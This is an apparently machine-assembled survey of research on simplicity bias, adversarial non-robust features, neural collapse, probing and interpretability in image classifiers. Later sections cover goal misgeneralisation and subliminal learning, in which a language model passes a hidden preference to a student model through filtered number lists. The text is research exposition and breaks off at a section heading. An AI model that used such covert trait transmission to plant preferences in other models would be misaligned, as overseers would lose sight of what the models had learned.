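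The first training step shows roughly why. Each example changes a feature's weight in proportion to y times the feature's value. This product is always 1 for the first feature, so the changes add up, but for the second it is 0, +1 or −1 and averages zero, so they cancel, much as they do with random labels. Once the first feature separates the classes, little loss remains to drive learning of the second.

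Simplicity bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another artificial dataset, the simple feature predicted the label 95 per cent of the time and each of 49 complex features predicted it perfectly. With the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each, six MLPs reached test accuracies between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent, which fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled. Training accuracy was at least 98.4 per cent, so the networks had apparently memorised many of the examples that the simple feature mispredicted instead of learning a better feature.

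It is uncertain how far this extends to natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define features for networks with a single hidden layer and establish the bias in those networks. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. If one group of images is simpler for a network to learn than another, the network may perform better on that group, even when both groups are the same size.

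Networks sometimes learn both cues. In an informal experiment, researchers averaged each MNIST digit pixel by pixel with a coarse black-and-white pattern that had the same label. A CNN trained only on these mixtures correctly classified more than half of the pure digits and more than half of the pure patterns. The two cues were probably closer in difficulty than a digit and a photograph of a vehicle.

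### Larger networks, ensembles and adversarial training

In Shah's experiments, the bias remained in wider and deeper networks, with other optimisers and activation functions, and with dropout or weight decay.

Ensembles helped only when their members had learned different features. When all the features were equally complex, networks with different seeds used different ones. Each network had a test accuracy of about 75 per cent, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 per cent. In another dataset, one feature was simpler than the rest but predicted only 75 per cent of the labels. Every network used it and misclassified the same examples, so the ensemble's accuracy stayed at 75 per cent. These tests used only artificial data.

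Adversarial training is meant to protect networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. At each step, the researcher searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains on the changed image. For the joined images, the group allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to between 98 and 99 per cent.

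Shah and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained networks still ignored the photographs, but they list an accuracy of about 50 per cent for shuffled photographs, which would mean that the networks depended on them. The same column gives about 50 per cent for ordinary networks too, which contradicts the main experiment. The column is probably mislabelled and the digits were shuffled instead, in which case the figures support the conclusion.

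Changing the initial weights had more effect. The group took networks that had already learned complex features and trained them further on data that also had a simple one. These networks came to use the simple feature, but they still relied somewhat on the complex ones if their initial weights were close enough to those of the earlier network. Pretraining might therefore affect which cue a network uses.

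### Faint patterns with matching labels

A cue can also be too faint for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes how Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which the faint cue and the visible one pointed to different classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that makes the classifier favour the target class, and repeat this 100 times while keeping the total change within a limit.
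4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the altered images and test it on ordinary test images with their true labels.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the square root of the summed squared changes could be at most 0.5. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each number changes by 0.009, or about two of the 255 steps from black to full brightness. A cat labelled "deer" still looks like a cat, so the training set seems to a person to be full of mistakes.

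The group chose targets at random for one set. In the other, each class's fixed target was the next class in the list, so every cat got the label "deer" and every deer the label "dog". They repeated the experiment with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad categories, such as dogs and insects.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Test accuracy, ImageNet groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
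| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Comparison with guessing understates the result for fixed targets, because a network that had learned the visible cue would label every cat a deer and get almost every test image wrong. To score 43.7 per cent, the network must have learned from the faint changes, and the same patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs of deer.

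Ilyas's group infers that ordinary images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. For two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f assigns a number to each image x. It is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0,

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary picks the worst allowed change δ for each image:

average of [ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0.

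A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Suppose a feature adds up half of the 3,072 pixel values and subtracts the other half. If the values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total would have a standard deviation of about 14. Changing every value by 0.009 in the right direction shifts the total by nearly 28. A change too small to see in any pixel can therefore shift the feature by more than it usually varies between images.

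The group also tried to remove such features by building new training images that had nearly the same representation as the originals in an adversarially trained network. After ordinary training on these images, a network classified 85.4 per cent of normal test images correctly, and 48.2 per cent when an attacker could make changes of up to 0.25. A network trained on the original images scored 95.3 and 4.5 per cent. Only the training images differed, so vulnerability to attack must depend partly on the data.

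Shared non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. When the researchers trained five architectures on the fixed-target set, adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the set.

The patterns may have some meaning to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, accepts that the patterns are useful for prediction and not just products of overfitting. But it describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

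### Leakage, copying and bugs

Several researchers published replies in 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether visible cues had leaked into the perturbations. When the targets are random, the original visible content of an image doesn't predict its new label. But the attack might still make each image labelled "cat" very slightly more cat-like, in ways a person could recognise if the changes were stronger. A network could learn this weak signal and do well on ordinary images of cats, where the signal is strong.

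Goh took ten linear features that small changes couldn't reverse and trained a linear classifier on them alone. With the random-target set, it reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on the normal test set, so robust features explain some of the result. Their share could be larger, because more complex features might pick up more leakage. With the fixed-target set, the same method scored 6.8 per cent, which is below chance. In that set, the visible cues strongly favour the wrong class, and a faint change can't outweigh them. The fixed-target result is therefore the stronger evidence for non-robust features.

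Eric Wallace suggested instead that the new network might be copying the old one. The altered images contain information about the classifier that produced them, so training on them could be a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's behaviour. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't just be copying the first one's weights. They add that if it copies the first one's features, that is what they had hypothesised. The test on ordinary photographs supports them, because copying features that were only quirks of the first network wouldn't help the second classify new images.

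Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. He searched for changes that made one ResNet-18 choose the target class while ten others still classified the image correctly. With a limit on the total change, these attacks succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time on the first network but fooled a newly trained one only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for standard attacks.

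He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack. On the ordinary test set, a network that had learned the faint cue would give the true class, and one that had learned the visible cue would give the next class in the list.

| Limit on the changes | Attack | Answers following the faint cue (%) | Answers following the visible cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | Standard | 33.2 | 27.3 |
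| Total change | Specific to one network | 2.8 | 70.8 |
| Change per pixel | Standard | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Change per pixel | Specific to one network | 2.5 | 75.9 |

The new network learned almost nothing about real photographs from perturbations specific to another network. Even with standard attacks, it followed the visible cue more often when the limit on perturbation size applied to each pixel. An ordinarily trained network therefore doesn't always favour the faint cue, and which cue it favours depends on how the researcher makes the perturbations.

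Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples from data that, he argues, has no non-robust features by any reasonable definition. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A good classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, changes of 0.01 made it misclassify almost all test images. The network was still robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels. This agrees with the finding by Arpit's group that memorising wrong labels brings the class boundaries closer to the data.

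Engstrom and colleagues accept all this and say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing a network's bugs won't be enough to make it robust. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival account based on superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have units, which makes the features interfere with one another.

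### Learning both cues and choosing later

If the training labels fit two rules, the labels alone don't determine which rule the researcher meant, but a training method can still learn both. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents DivDis, a method that does this in two stages. The first stage learns several classifiers that all fit the labelled images but disagree on a second, unlabelled set. The second stage uses labels for a few images in that set to choose between the classifiers.

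On the joined images, the first stage would ideally produce one classifier that uses the digits and another that uses the vehicles. They would agree on the whole training set but disagree on a 0 above a truck. If a person labels that image "truck", the vehicle classifier is probably the right one. A few more labels would make the choice more reliable, since the vehicle classifier is wrong on about one image in twenty.

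The method needs unlabelled images in which the cues conflict. If every 0 in the second set were above an automobile, the classifiers would have no natural way to disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports that DivDis performs substantially better than earlier methods when the training labels leave the intended rule very unclear, and that it requires a modest amount of extra data.

### Unintended goals in miniature

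AI safety researchers use two-cue images as small models of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies the idea to existing image classifiers. In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained a network on images of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. The network classified any animal in snow as a wolf, so it can be described as having the goal of detecting snow. Another network, meant to detect tumours, had learned to detect the rulers in the photographs.

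*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, defines this ambiguity formally. Training is ambiguous between two goals if the best ways of acting are the same for both in every training situation. The paper proves that a system trained this way may pursue the wrong goal in other situations. The joined images meet this condition, since "classify the digit" and "classify the vehicle" have the same correct answers throughout training. The theorem doesn't establish which goal a system will learn, but Shah's experiment shows which one ordinary training favours in this case.

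One proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept correctly to cases where its usual signs no longer occur together. A benchmark for this uses pictures of a face above a word. In the labelled pictures the two always match, for example a smiling face with the word "HAPPY", so the label could refer to either. The aim is to learn both meanings using unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word conflict.

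One critic asked what would stop an entrant from cropping the pictures and training one classifier on the faces and another on the words. The benchmark's makers replied that they ask people not to cheat by using their own knowledge of the features. Another critic found this rule reasonable for testing a general method but odd for safety engineering, where a buyer would want a solution to use as much knowledge of the problem as possible. The makers agreed that companies should use such knowledge, but they intended the benchmark as a toy model of a monitoring system that would detect and correct unexpected conflicts between features after deployment.

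That answers the second criticism better than the first. The rule against cropping matters because, in a deployed system, nobody may know in advance what the competing cues are. The benchmark has two cues in separate, known parts of the picture, so success on it would be weak evidence about cues that overlap or that nobody has thought of.

*CoinRun* (2023) uses an algorithm called ACE to extend the approach from still images to a video game in which an agent learns to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent may learn to run to the end instead of looking for the coin. The paper suggests that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation, which is a large claim from one test environment. This ambiguity is also easy to remove, since *Goal Misgeneralization* notes that even mild variation in the coin's position during training leads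 the agent to learn the intended goal.

### Vision transformers and pretrained models

Shah's image experiments used CNNs trained from scratch. Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, and many are pretrained on much larger image collections. A pretrained model may already represent cars and trucks well, so it might learn to use a vehicle as a cue nearly as easily as a digit.

According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), most studies of the bias used small models or controllable tasks, and researchers had not validated the usual measures on large models. The paper varies the strength of the bias in large vision models and compares their performance on a range of image tasks. Differences between such models can be subtle because training on large-scale data makes them similar, but the paper reports that the strength of the bias differs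 between architectures. The size of an effect measured in one type of network may therefore not apply to another.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* covers ResNets, newer CNNs, two kinds of vision transformer, and two kinds of pretrained model, DINOv2 (trained on images without labels) and OpenCLIP (trained on images with captions). The study overlays a texture on a picture of an object and measures how often a model chooses the texture's class when the two conflict. It also weakens each cue separately, because a model that chooses the texture in a conflict might still recognise the object when the texture is faint. Its main question is whether a cue's precision predicts how much models within the same family rely on it.

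*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tests explanation-guided learning, which trains networks to base their answers on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. It uses small images of Fashion-MNIST clothing on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, with an added shortcut that matches the correct class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of training images. At 95 per cent, a network that used only the shortcut would be right on 95 per cent of similar images, but on only 10 per cent once the researchers assigned the shortcut at random.

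One paper compares a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. If a method works on both, it doesn't depend on one type of network. But if the networks differ in how much they use the shortcut, the comparison can't show whether the cause is the architecture or the pretraining. Separating these causes would require a transformer trained from scratch or a pretrained ResNet.

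## What the hidden layers represent

Shah's group could tell which cue their networks used because they had put both cues into the images. Researchers don't know the cues in ordinary photographs in advance, so they also study the representations in a network's hidden layers and the weights that produce them.

### Neural collapse

A network that already classifies every training image correctly still changes if training continues, because the loss can keep falling. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the last hidden layer then settles into a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four parts:

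1. The representations of all training images in a class move towards a single point, the class mean.
2. Measured from the average of all the class means, the class means are equally far away, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest that all pairs can share.
3. The output weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The network assigns an image to the class whose mean is closest to the image's representation.

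A short calculation gives the angle. Take the means of C classes, subtract their average from each, and scale the results to length 1. Let c be the cosine between any two of them. Since the centred means add up to zero, the squared length of their sum is also zero. Multiplying it out gives C terms equal to 1 (each mean with itself) and C(C − 1) terms equal to c:

0 = C + C(C − 1)c, so c = −1/(C − 1).

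For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. Ten vectors can't all be further apart than this, because the squared length of their sum would then be negative. For three classes the cosine would be −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees, and the class means would form an equilateral triangle.

Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 and ImageNet. Test accuracy was lower at the end of training than when training error first reached zero in only three of the 21 combinations of network and image set. They suggested that collapse improves generalisation and makes networks more robust. But the whole network keeps changing after training error reaches zero, so this comparison can't show that collapse caused any improvement.

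### Collapse on random labels

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that leaves out the images to explain why collapse is so common. The model treats each training image's representation as a list of numbers that can be set freely during training. Training minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the representations and the output weights. The paper proves that every best solution has the collapsed arrangement if the classes are equally large and each representation has at least as many numbers as there are classes.

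The penalty grows with the length of the vectors. The network can put the correct logit far above the others with the smallest penalty by spreading the classes out evenly and giving every image in a class the same representation.

If the images don't matter, collapse should also occur when the labels are unrelated to them. The group trained four-layer MLPs and ResNet-18s of various widths on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. Wider networks fitted more of the labels and collapsed more. The random-label experiments showed that such networks do no better than guessing on new images, so collapse doesn't show that a network has learned what the classes look like.

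Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with correct labels, using SGD and two other optimisers. All the networks collapsed, but their test accuracies differed noticeably. The group concluded that collapse doesn't depend on the training algorithm, a claim that *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) disputes.

If the output weights always end up in the same arrangement, apart from a rotation, as the theory predicts, they don't need to be trained. The group fixed them in that arrangement from the start and got the same accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as with ordinary training. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this would cut the number of trained parameters by about 8 per cent.

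### Collapse on new images

Generalisation concerns new images, so Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse separately on training and test images. Their measure is

average squared distance of the images from their class mean / average squared distance of the class means from their overall average.

A ratio near zero means that each class has shrunk almost to a point compared with the distances between classes. ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks were trained on five image sets for 80,000 steps. On training images the ratio usually came close to zero, but it stayed clearly above zero for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On test images it did not come close to zero in any experiment.

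In an interview with AIhub, *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), researchers from the original group said they saw collapse on test data, but at a much slower rate. If collapse is slow enough, it could look like no collapse after 80,000 steps. However, Hui and colleagues have an argument against full collapse on new images that doesn't depend on how long the network trains. If every new image ended up exactly at the mean of its correct class, the network would be as accurate as any classifier can be, even if it had trained on only ten images. They also didn't find a weaker kind of collapse, possible in principle, in which new images land on one of the class points but not always the right one.

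Training collapse can be strongest in the networks that generalise worst. The group trained ResNet-18s on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and stopped each run at the same very low loss. With more training images, the representations of test images became less scattered within each class, while those of training images became more scattered. The group expects the difference on training images to vanish with unlimited training, so this result partly depends on when they stopped training.

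A collapsed layer also discards differences within a class. Suppose a network learns only to separate five kinds of animal from five kinds of object, and every image ends up at one of two points. A new output layer that has to name all ten kinds can then get at most one image in five right. To test this in practice, the group trained a ResNet-18 to separate four CIFAR-10 animals from four vehicles and saved copies during training. They then trained each copy further, on other images, to tell all eight classes apart. Copies with more collapse reached lower accuracy on the new task, and the same was true of an MLP that had first learned to separate odd digits from even ones. The more collapsed copies had presumably also trained for longer, so collapse may not be the only cause. The loss of detail fits the earlier finding that retraining only the last layer reveals hardly any memorisation.

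A network also doesn't need to collapse to generalise. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports that suppressing collapse during training left generalisation intact. It proposes that collapse is only one route to flat solutions, and that generalisation depends on flatness. The evidence on flatness is mixed, so the second claim is harder to accept, but the experimental result doesn't depend on it.

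Many networks may never train long enough to collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps, either in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds and of celebrities or in the language model BERT-Base trained on two text classification tasks. Collapse is therefore unlikely to explain why ordinary training produces biased classifiers on these datasets, which are standard tests for reliance on misleading cues.

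### Collapse in language models

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token that could come next. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for neural collapse in 230 small language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They trained the models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models.

The conditions are very unfavourable for collapse. The stories use 29,233 different tokens, but the models' representations have at most 1,024 dimensions, which allow at most 1,025 classes to be separated by equal angles that are as wide as possible. Some tokens are also far more common than others. No model can predict every token correctly, because the same text can continue in different ways. For example, more than half of the text sequences begin "Once upon a time", and a comma follows only about three-quarters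 of the time. The models also trained for at most ten epochs.

Even so, parts of the pattern developed as the models became larger and trained for longer. Representations that preceded the same token became less scattered, and the class means spread more evenly in all directions. The output layer also agreed more often with a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. All three changes were associated with lower loss on held-out text. However, the output weights did not align with the class means.

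Larger models usually predict better, so size alone could produce these correlations. To hold size constant, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of their training data. Agreement with the nearest-mean classifier accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in loss on held-out text (p = 0.0001), and the evenness of the spread accounted for nearly as much. Scatter within classes, the property closest to the original idea of collapse, accounted for only 19 per cent (p = 0.0485). This weaker result could be chance, because they tested seven properties, and seven independent tests of pure noise would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 30 per cent of the time. The first two correlations are too strong to dismiss as chance, but they come from one small architecture trained for a single epoch. They also don't show that tidier representations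 improve prediction, since a better ability to distinguish contexts might produce both.

### Reading classes out of a hidden layer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's hidden activations without changing the network. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, like an ordinary output layer. If the probe classifies new images better than chance, the hidden layer contains information about the class in a form that one more layer could use. The new readouts that Chou's group trained to study double descent also served as probes.

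Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, used probes to find out what is left of the true classes in a network that has memorised wrong labels. They trained seven combinations of network and data:

- MLPs on MNIST and CIFAR-10;
- CNNs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10;
- AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet;
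- a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Each training label had a 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent chance of being replaced by one drawn at random from all the classes. Training ended when the network fitted at least 99 per cent of these labels, or after 500 epochs.

Their main probe compares a new image with a subspace for each class. A subspace is a line, a plane or their equivalent in more dimensions. The probe works in four steps:

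1. Collect a layer's representations of all the training images that carry a given label, right or wrong.
2. Find the main directions in which these representations vary, enough of them to cover 99 per cent of the variation. These directions define the subspace for that label.
3. Project the new image's representation onto each subspace, and measure the angle between the representation and its projection.
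4. Choose the label with the smallest angle.

For example, suppose a representation consists of the three numbers (2, 2, 1). If the subspace for "cat" contains all points whose third number is zero, the projection is (2, 2, 0), at an angle of 19 degrees to the representation. If the subspace for "dog" contains all points whose first number is zero, the projection is (0, 2, 1), at an angle of 42 degrees. The probe classifies the representation as "cat" because that angle is smaller.

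The probe is trained only on the same corrupted labels as the network. Yet for most networks trained on corrupted labels, the probe classified test images more accurately than the network itself when applied to at least one layer. Early in training, the two accuracies mostly rose together. As the network then fitted the wrong labels, its test accuracy fell sharply, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers fell less and levelled off higher.

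As with the mislabelled 3s earlier, the correct label remains the most common one in each class, even at a corruption level of 80 per cent. A probe that summarises thousands of images at once can detect this pattern, but a network that fits every label individually must also reproduce the errors.

### Information that the network does not use

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 1 for every cat and 0 for everything else, but all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe could identify every cat from this unit, but deleting the unit would change none of the network's answers.

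Ketha and Ramaswamy also tested their networks before training, with random weights. The networks' own predictions were at chance level, but the subspace probe was well above it. In some early layers of the ResNet-18, at high corruption levels, the probe on the untrained network was more accurate than the network's best test accuracy during training. These layers have 16,384 activations per image, and random weights can preserve much of what makes two pictures similar. A good part of the probe's accuracy there must therefore come from the images and the probe's own calculation rather than from learning.

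The subspace probe can also draw curved boundaries between classes, which an output layer cannot, because comparing angles with subspaces amounts to comparing sums of squares. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore also built a linear probe. It did better than the subspace probe in some cases, especially with many wrong labels, but on the ResNet-18 the subspace probe's best layers were more accurate.

They then copied the linear probe's weights into the network's output layer. In many cases, this raised the network's test accuracy without further training. In these networks, the last hidden layer contained information about the true classes that the original output layer did not fully use, although an ordinary output layer could have. This agrees with the evidence from double descent that much of the harm from label noise occurs in the output layer.

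### A hidden labelling rule

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its answers change. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, set a challenge that called for this kind of work. He labelled the MNIST images 0 or 1 by a secret rule, trained a CNN on them, and asked others to work out the rule from the trained network. The solvers had the images but not the labels. Casper told them that the rule was simple and that the network was 95.58 per cent accurate on the test set. He also gave them a picture of a handwritten 1 as a clue.

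A team that took up the challenge at a weekend hackathon focused on the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 units. They plotted the layer's activations for many images along the two directions of greatest variation, and the points formed a V. Images that the network put in class 0 lay near the corner, and those it put in class 1 lay along the two arms.

Next, the team generated an input picture for each unit that maximised its activation. Most of the clear pictures looked like either a 1 or the negative of a 1, dark along the stroke and bright elsewhere. When they ran the clue picture through the network, it landed at the far end of one arm. The negative of the clue lay in the direction of the other arm.

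The team then looked for a formula that would separate the two classes, and after some trial and error arrived at the score

s = sum over all pixels of image × (clue − 0.5).

A bright pixel raises the score s where the clue is white and lowers it where the clue is black. Their rule assigns an image to class 0 if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 otherwise. Class 1 therefore contains both images very like the clue and images very unlike it, such as a large round 0. The rule matched the network's answer for 96.2 per cent of the images, and Casper confirmed that the rule was correct.

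### Testing the explanation

A formula can match a network's answers without describing how the network reaches them. The team proposed that 48 of the 200 units detect a 1, 31 detect its negative, and the other 121 do nothing useful. They first tested this by setting groups of units to zero, but that pushed almost every image into class 1. The units that detect the negative rest below zero, so setting them to zero partly switched them on.

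When they set each unit to its lowest value in the dataset instead, the results matched the explanation. Without the units for the negative, the network did no better than chance on images that resemble the negative, but did almost as well as before on images that resemble a 1. Removing the other group had the opposite effect.

In a stricter test, called causal scrubbing, the team replaced activations with those from other images wherever their explanation implied that the swap shouldn't matter. For example, if a unit that detects a 1 should be active, they replaced its activation with one from another image with nearly the same score s. If the unit should be inactive, they used any image without a 1-like shape. The useless units got activations from random images. With all these swaps made at once, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's answers stayed the same.

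The remaining 6 per cent or so shows that the explanation is incomplete. The team also couldn't tell from the network alone whether the network or their rule was wrong on the images where the two disagreed. A network that is right about 96 per cent of the time would disagree with the true rule on about 4 per cent of images, but it might also disagree that often with a slightly wrong rule. Only Casper, who knew the answer, could settle this. Their explanation also starts at the 200 units, so it doesn't cover how the convolutional layers compute the similarity to a 1. The clue had supplied the template, so the result doesn't show that the team could have found the rule without the clue.

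### Networks with weights that can be read directly

The team needed thousands of images to see what the units did, because the effect of a standard unit's weights depends on the image. The unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs for some images and zero for others. A bilinear network avoids this by using units that multiply two weighted sums of their inputs.

Take a unit with two input pixels, x_1 and x_2, and the sums x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2. Its output is

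(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2) = x_1² − x_2².

The unit responds positively to the first pixel and negatively to the second, which neither sum reveals by itself. The same rearrangement works for a whole layer of such units. For a network with one bilinear layer, and leaving out constants, the logit of each digit can be written as

λ_1(u_1 · x)² + λ_2(u_2 · x)² + …,

where x is the image, each u is a pattern of 784 pixel weights, and u · x is the sum of the products of pattern and image. The numbers λ give the strength of each pattern and whether it counts for or against the digit. (The patterns are the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights, and the λs are its eigenvalues.) This is exact, and a researcher can calculate it from the weights alone and look at each pattern as a picture.

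Pearce, Dooms and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained on MNIST rely mostly on a few patterns to recognise each digit, and that the strongest patterns often look like recognisable strokes. The patterns were clearest when the group added noise to the training images. Without noise, they were more speckled and put weight on isolated pixels, a sign of overfitting that was visible without running any test images.

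Casper's rule would be very short in this form. The limits −17,305 and −7,762 are both about 4,772 away from their midpoint, −12,534, so an image belongs to class 1 when

(s + 12,534)² > 4,772².

A bilinear network with constants could compute this with a single squared term, but Casper's CNN used 79 units in two groups. Knowing the rule behind the labels therefore doesn't tell a researcher what to expect inside the network.

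### Whether there is an algorithm to find

Alex Cloud recommends testing ideas on MNIST first. In 2022, he applied that advice to reverse engineering and decided not to work on it. He reasoned that a small MLP's operations might be enough to predict digits accurately without containing any algorithm that a person would find satisfying. He thought the same could be true of large language models.

Casper's challenge only partly answers Cloud's concern, because Casper had built a simple rule into the labels and told the solvers he had. People who write a 3 don't follow a formula, and a network trained on real digits may rely on thousands of weak regularities that have no shorter description than the weights. The bilinear networks are better evidence against the concern, because they learned from the real digit labels and still depended mainly on a few patterns per digit. But a list of strokes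 and their strengths may not be the kind of algorithm Cloud had in mind, and the speckled patterns in networks trained without noise are closer to what he feared.

A few successes can't refute Cloud's claim, which was only that such an algorithm might be missing, but they do count against giving up on small classifiers in general. How much a researcher can understand evidently depends on the task, the type of unit and how the network was trained. Tests like the team's can measure how much of the network's behaviour an explanation covers. It is harder to show that a network contains no such algorithm, because researchers may simply have missed it.

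## A student network that learns digits from noise images

Alex Cloud also used MNIST to check a strange result from language models. In 2025, he, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through data unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. In their best-known example, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to owls and trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than it had before this training.

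In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They kept only answers of at most ten whole numbers between 0 and 999, and trained the second model, the student, on up to 10,000 of them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal 2,000 times, it answered "cat" 91.1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for the original model. A control student, trained on numbers from a model with no instruction about cats, answered "cat" 2.9 per cent of the time.

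The effect of the numbers depends on which model is trained on them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a student on the teacher's numbers when both were copies of the same Qwen model, and the student's share of "cat" answers rose from 2.0 to 67.7 per cent. When they trained Qwen models of four other sizes on the same numbers, the share changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

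Cloud's group wanted to know whether subliminal learning was specific to language models or a general property of neural networks, so they tested it with MNIST classifiers. In their first attempt, the student network picked up a bias towards answering "0" from its teacher. In the published version, the student picks up the ability to classify all ten digits.

### Three extra outputs

The network is an MLP with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, or about 270,000 parameters. Ten outputs are the usual digit logits, and the other three have no assigned meaning. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, as follows:

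1. Draw random initial weights and give the same ones to a teacher and a student.
2. Train the teacher on 50,000 MNIST images for five epochs, using only the ten digit logits in the loss.
3. Make 60,000 noise images by drawing every pixel at random.
4. Run the noise images through the teacher and record its three extra outputs.
5. Train the student for five epochs to match those three outputs on the noise images.
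6. Test the student's digit logits on the MNIST test set.

The student trains without digits, labels or the teacher's digit logits. Yet its accuracy on real digits averaged 55.3 per cent over 100 seeds, with individual runs ranging from 26 to 76 per cent. Cloud's group had also reported more than 50 per cent. The training data is small too. Kitkana and Arora compared the three outputs after a softmax, which leaves two independent numbers per image, so the student learned from 120,000 numbers in total.

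The extra outputs are weighted sums of the activations in the second hidden layer. Training the teacher on digits doesn't change the weights in these sums, but it changes the hidden layers, so the sums change too. To match the teacher's sums, the student has to change its own hidden layers. Its digit outputs keep their initial random weights, which are the same ones the teacher started with. If the student's hidden layers change in roughly the same way as the teacher's did, those weights will produce the right digit fairly often.

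### Controls

Li and colleagues tested this explanation on a smaller MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 extra outputs. The teacher's accuracy was 96.4 per cent.

| Student | Accuracy on real digits (%) |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16 |
| Same initial weights, no training | 8.37 |
| Different initial weights | 9.52 |
| Same initial weights, trains only the extra outputs' weights | 8.37 |
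| Same initial weights, trains only the hidden layer | 73.11 |

The most important control is the student whose initial weights differed from its teacher's. It was trained in the same way, by a teacher that was about as accurate, but it did no better than guessing. Training on noise images and extra outputs is therefore not enough by itself for a student to learn digits.

Training only the hidden layer worked almost as well as training the whole network, so the student's gain comes from changes in that layer. Training only the extra outputs' weights could not have helped, because the digit logits don't depend on those weights.

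### Why a small step goes the right way

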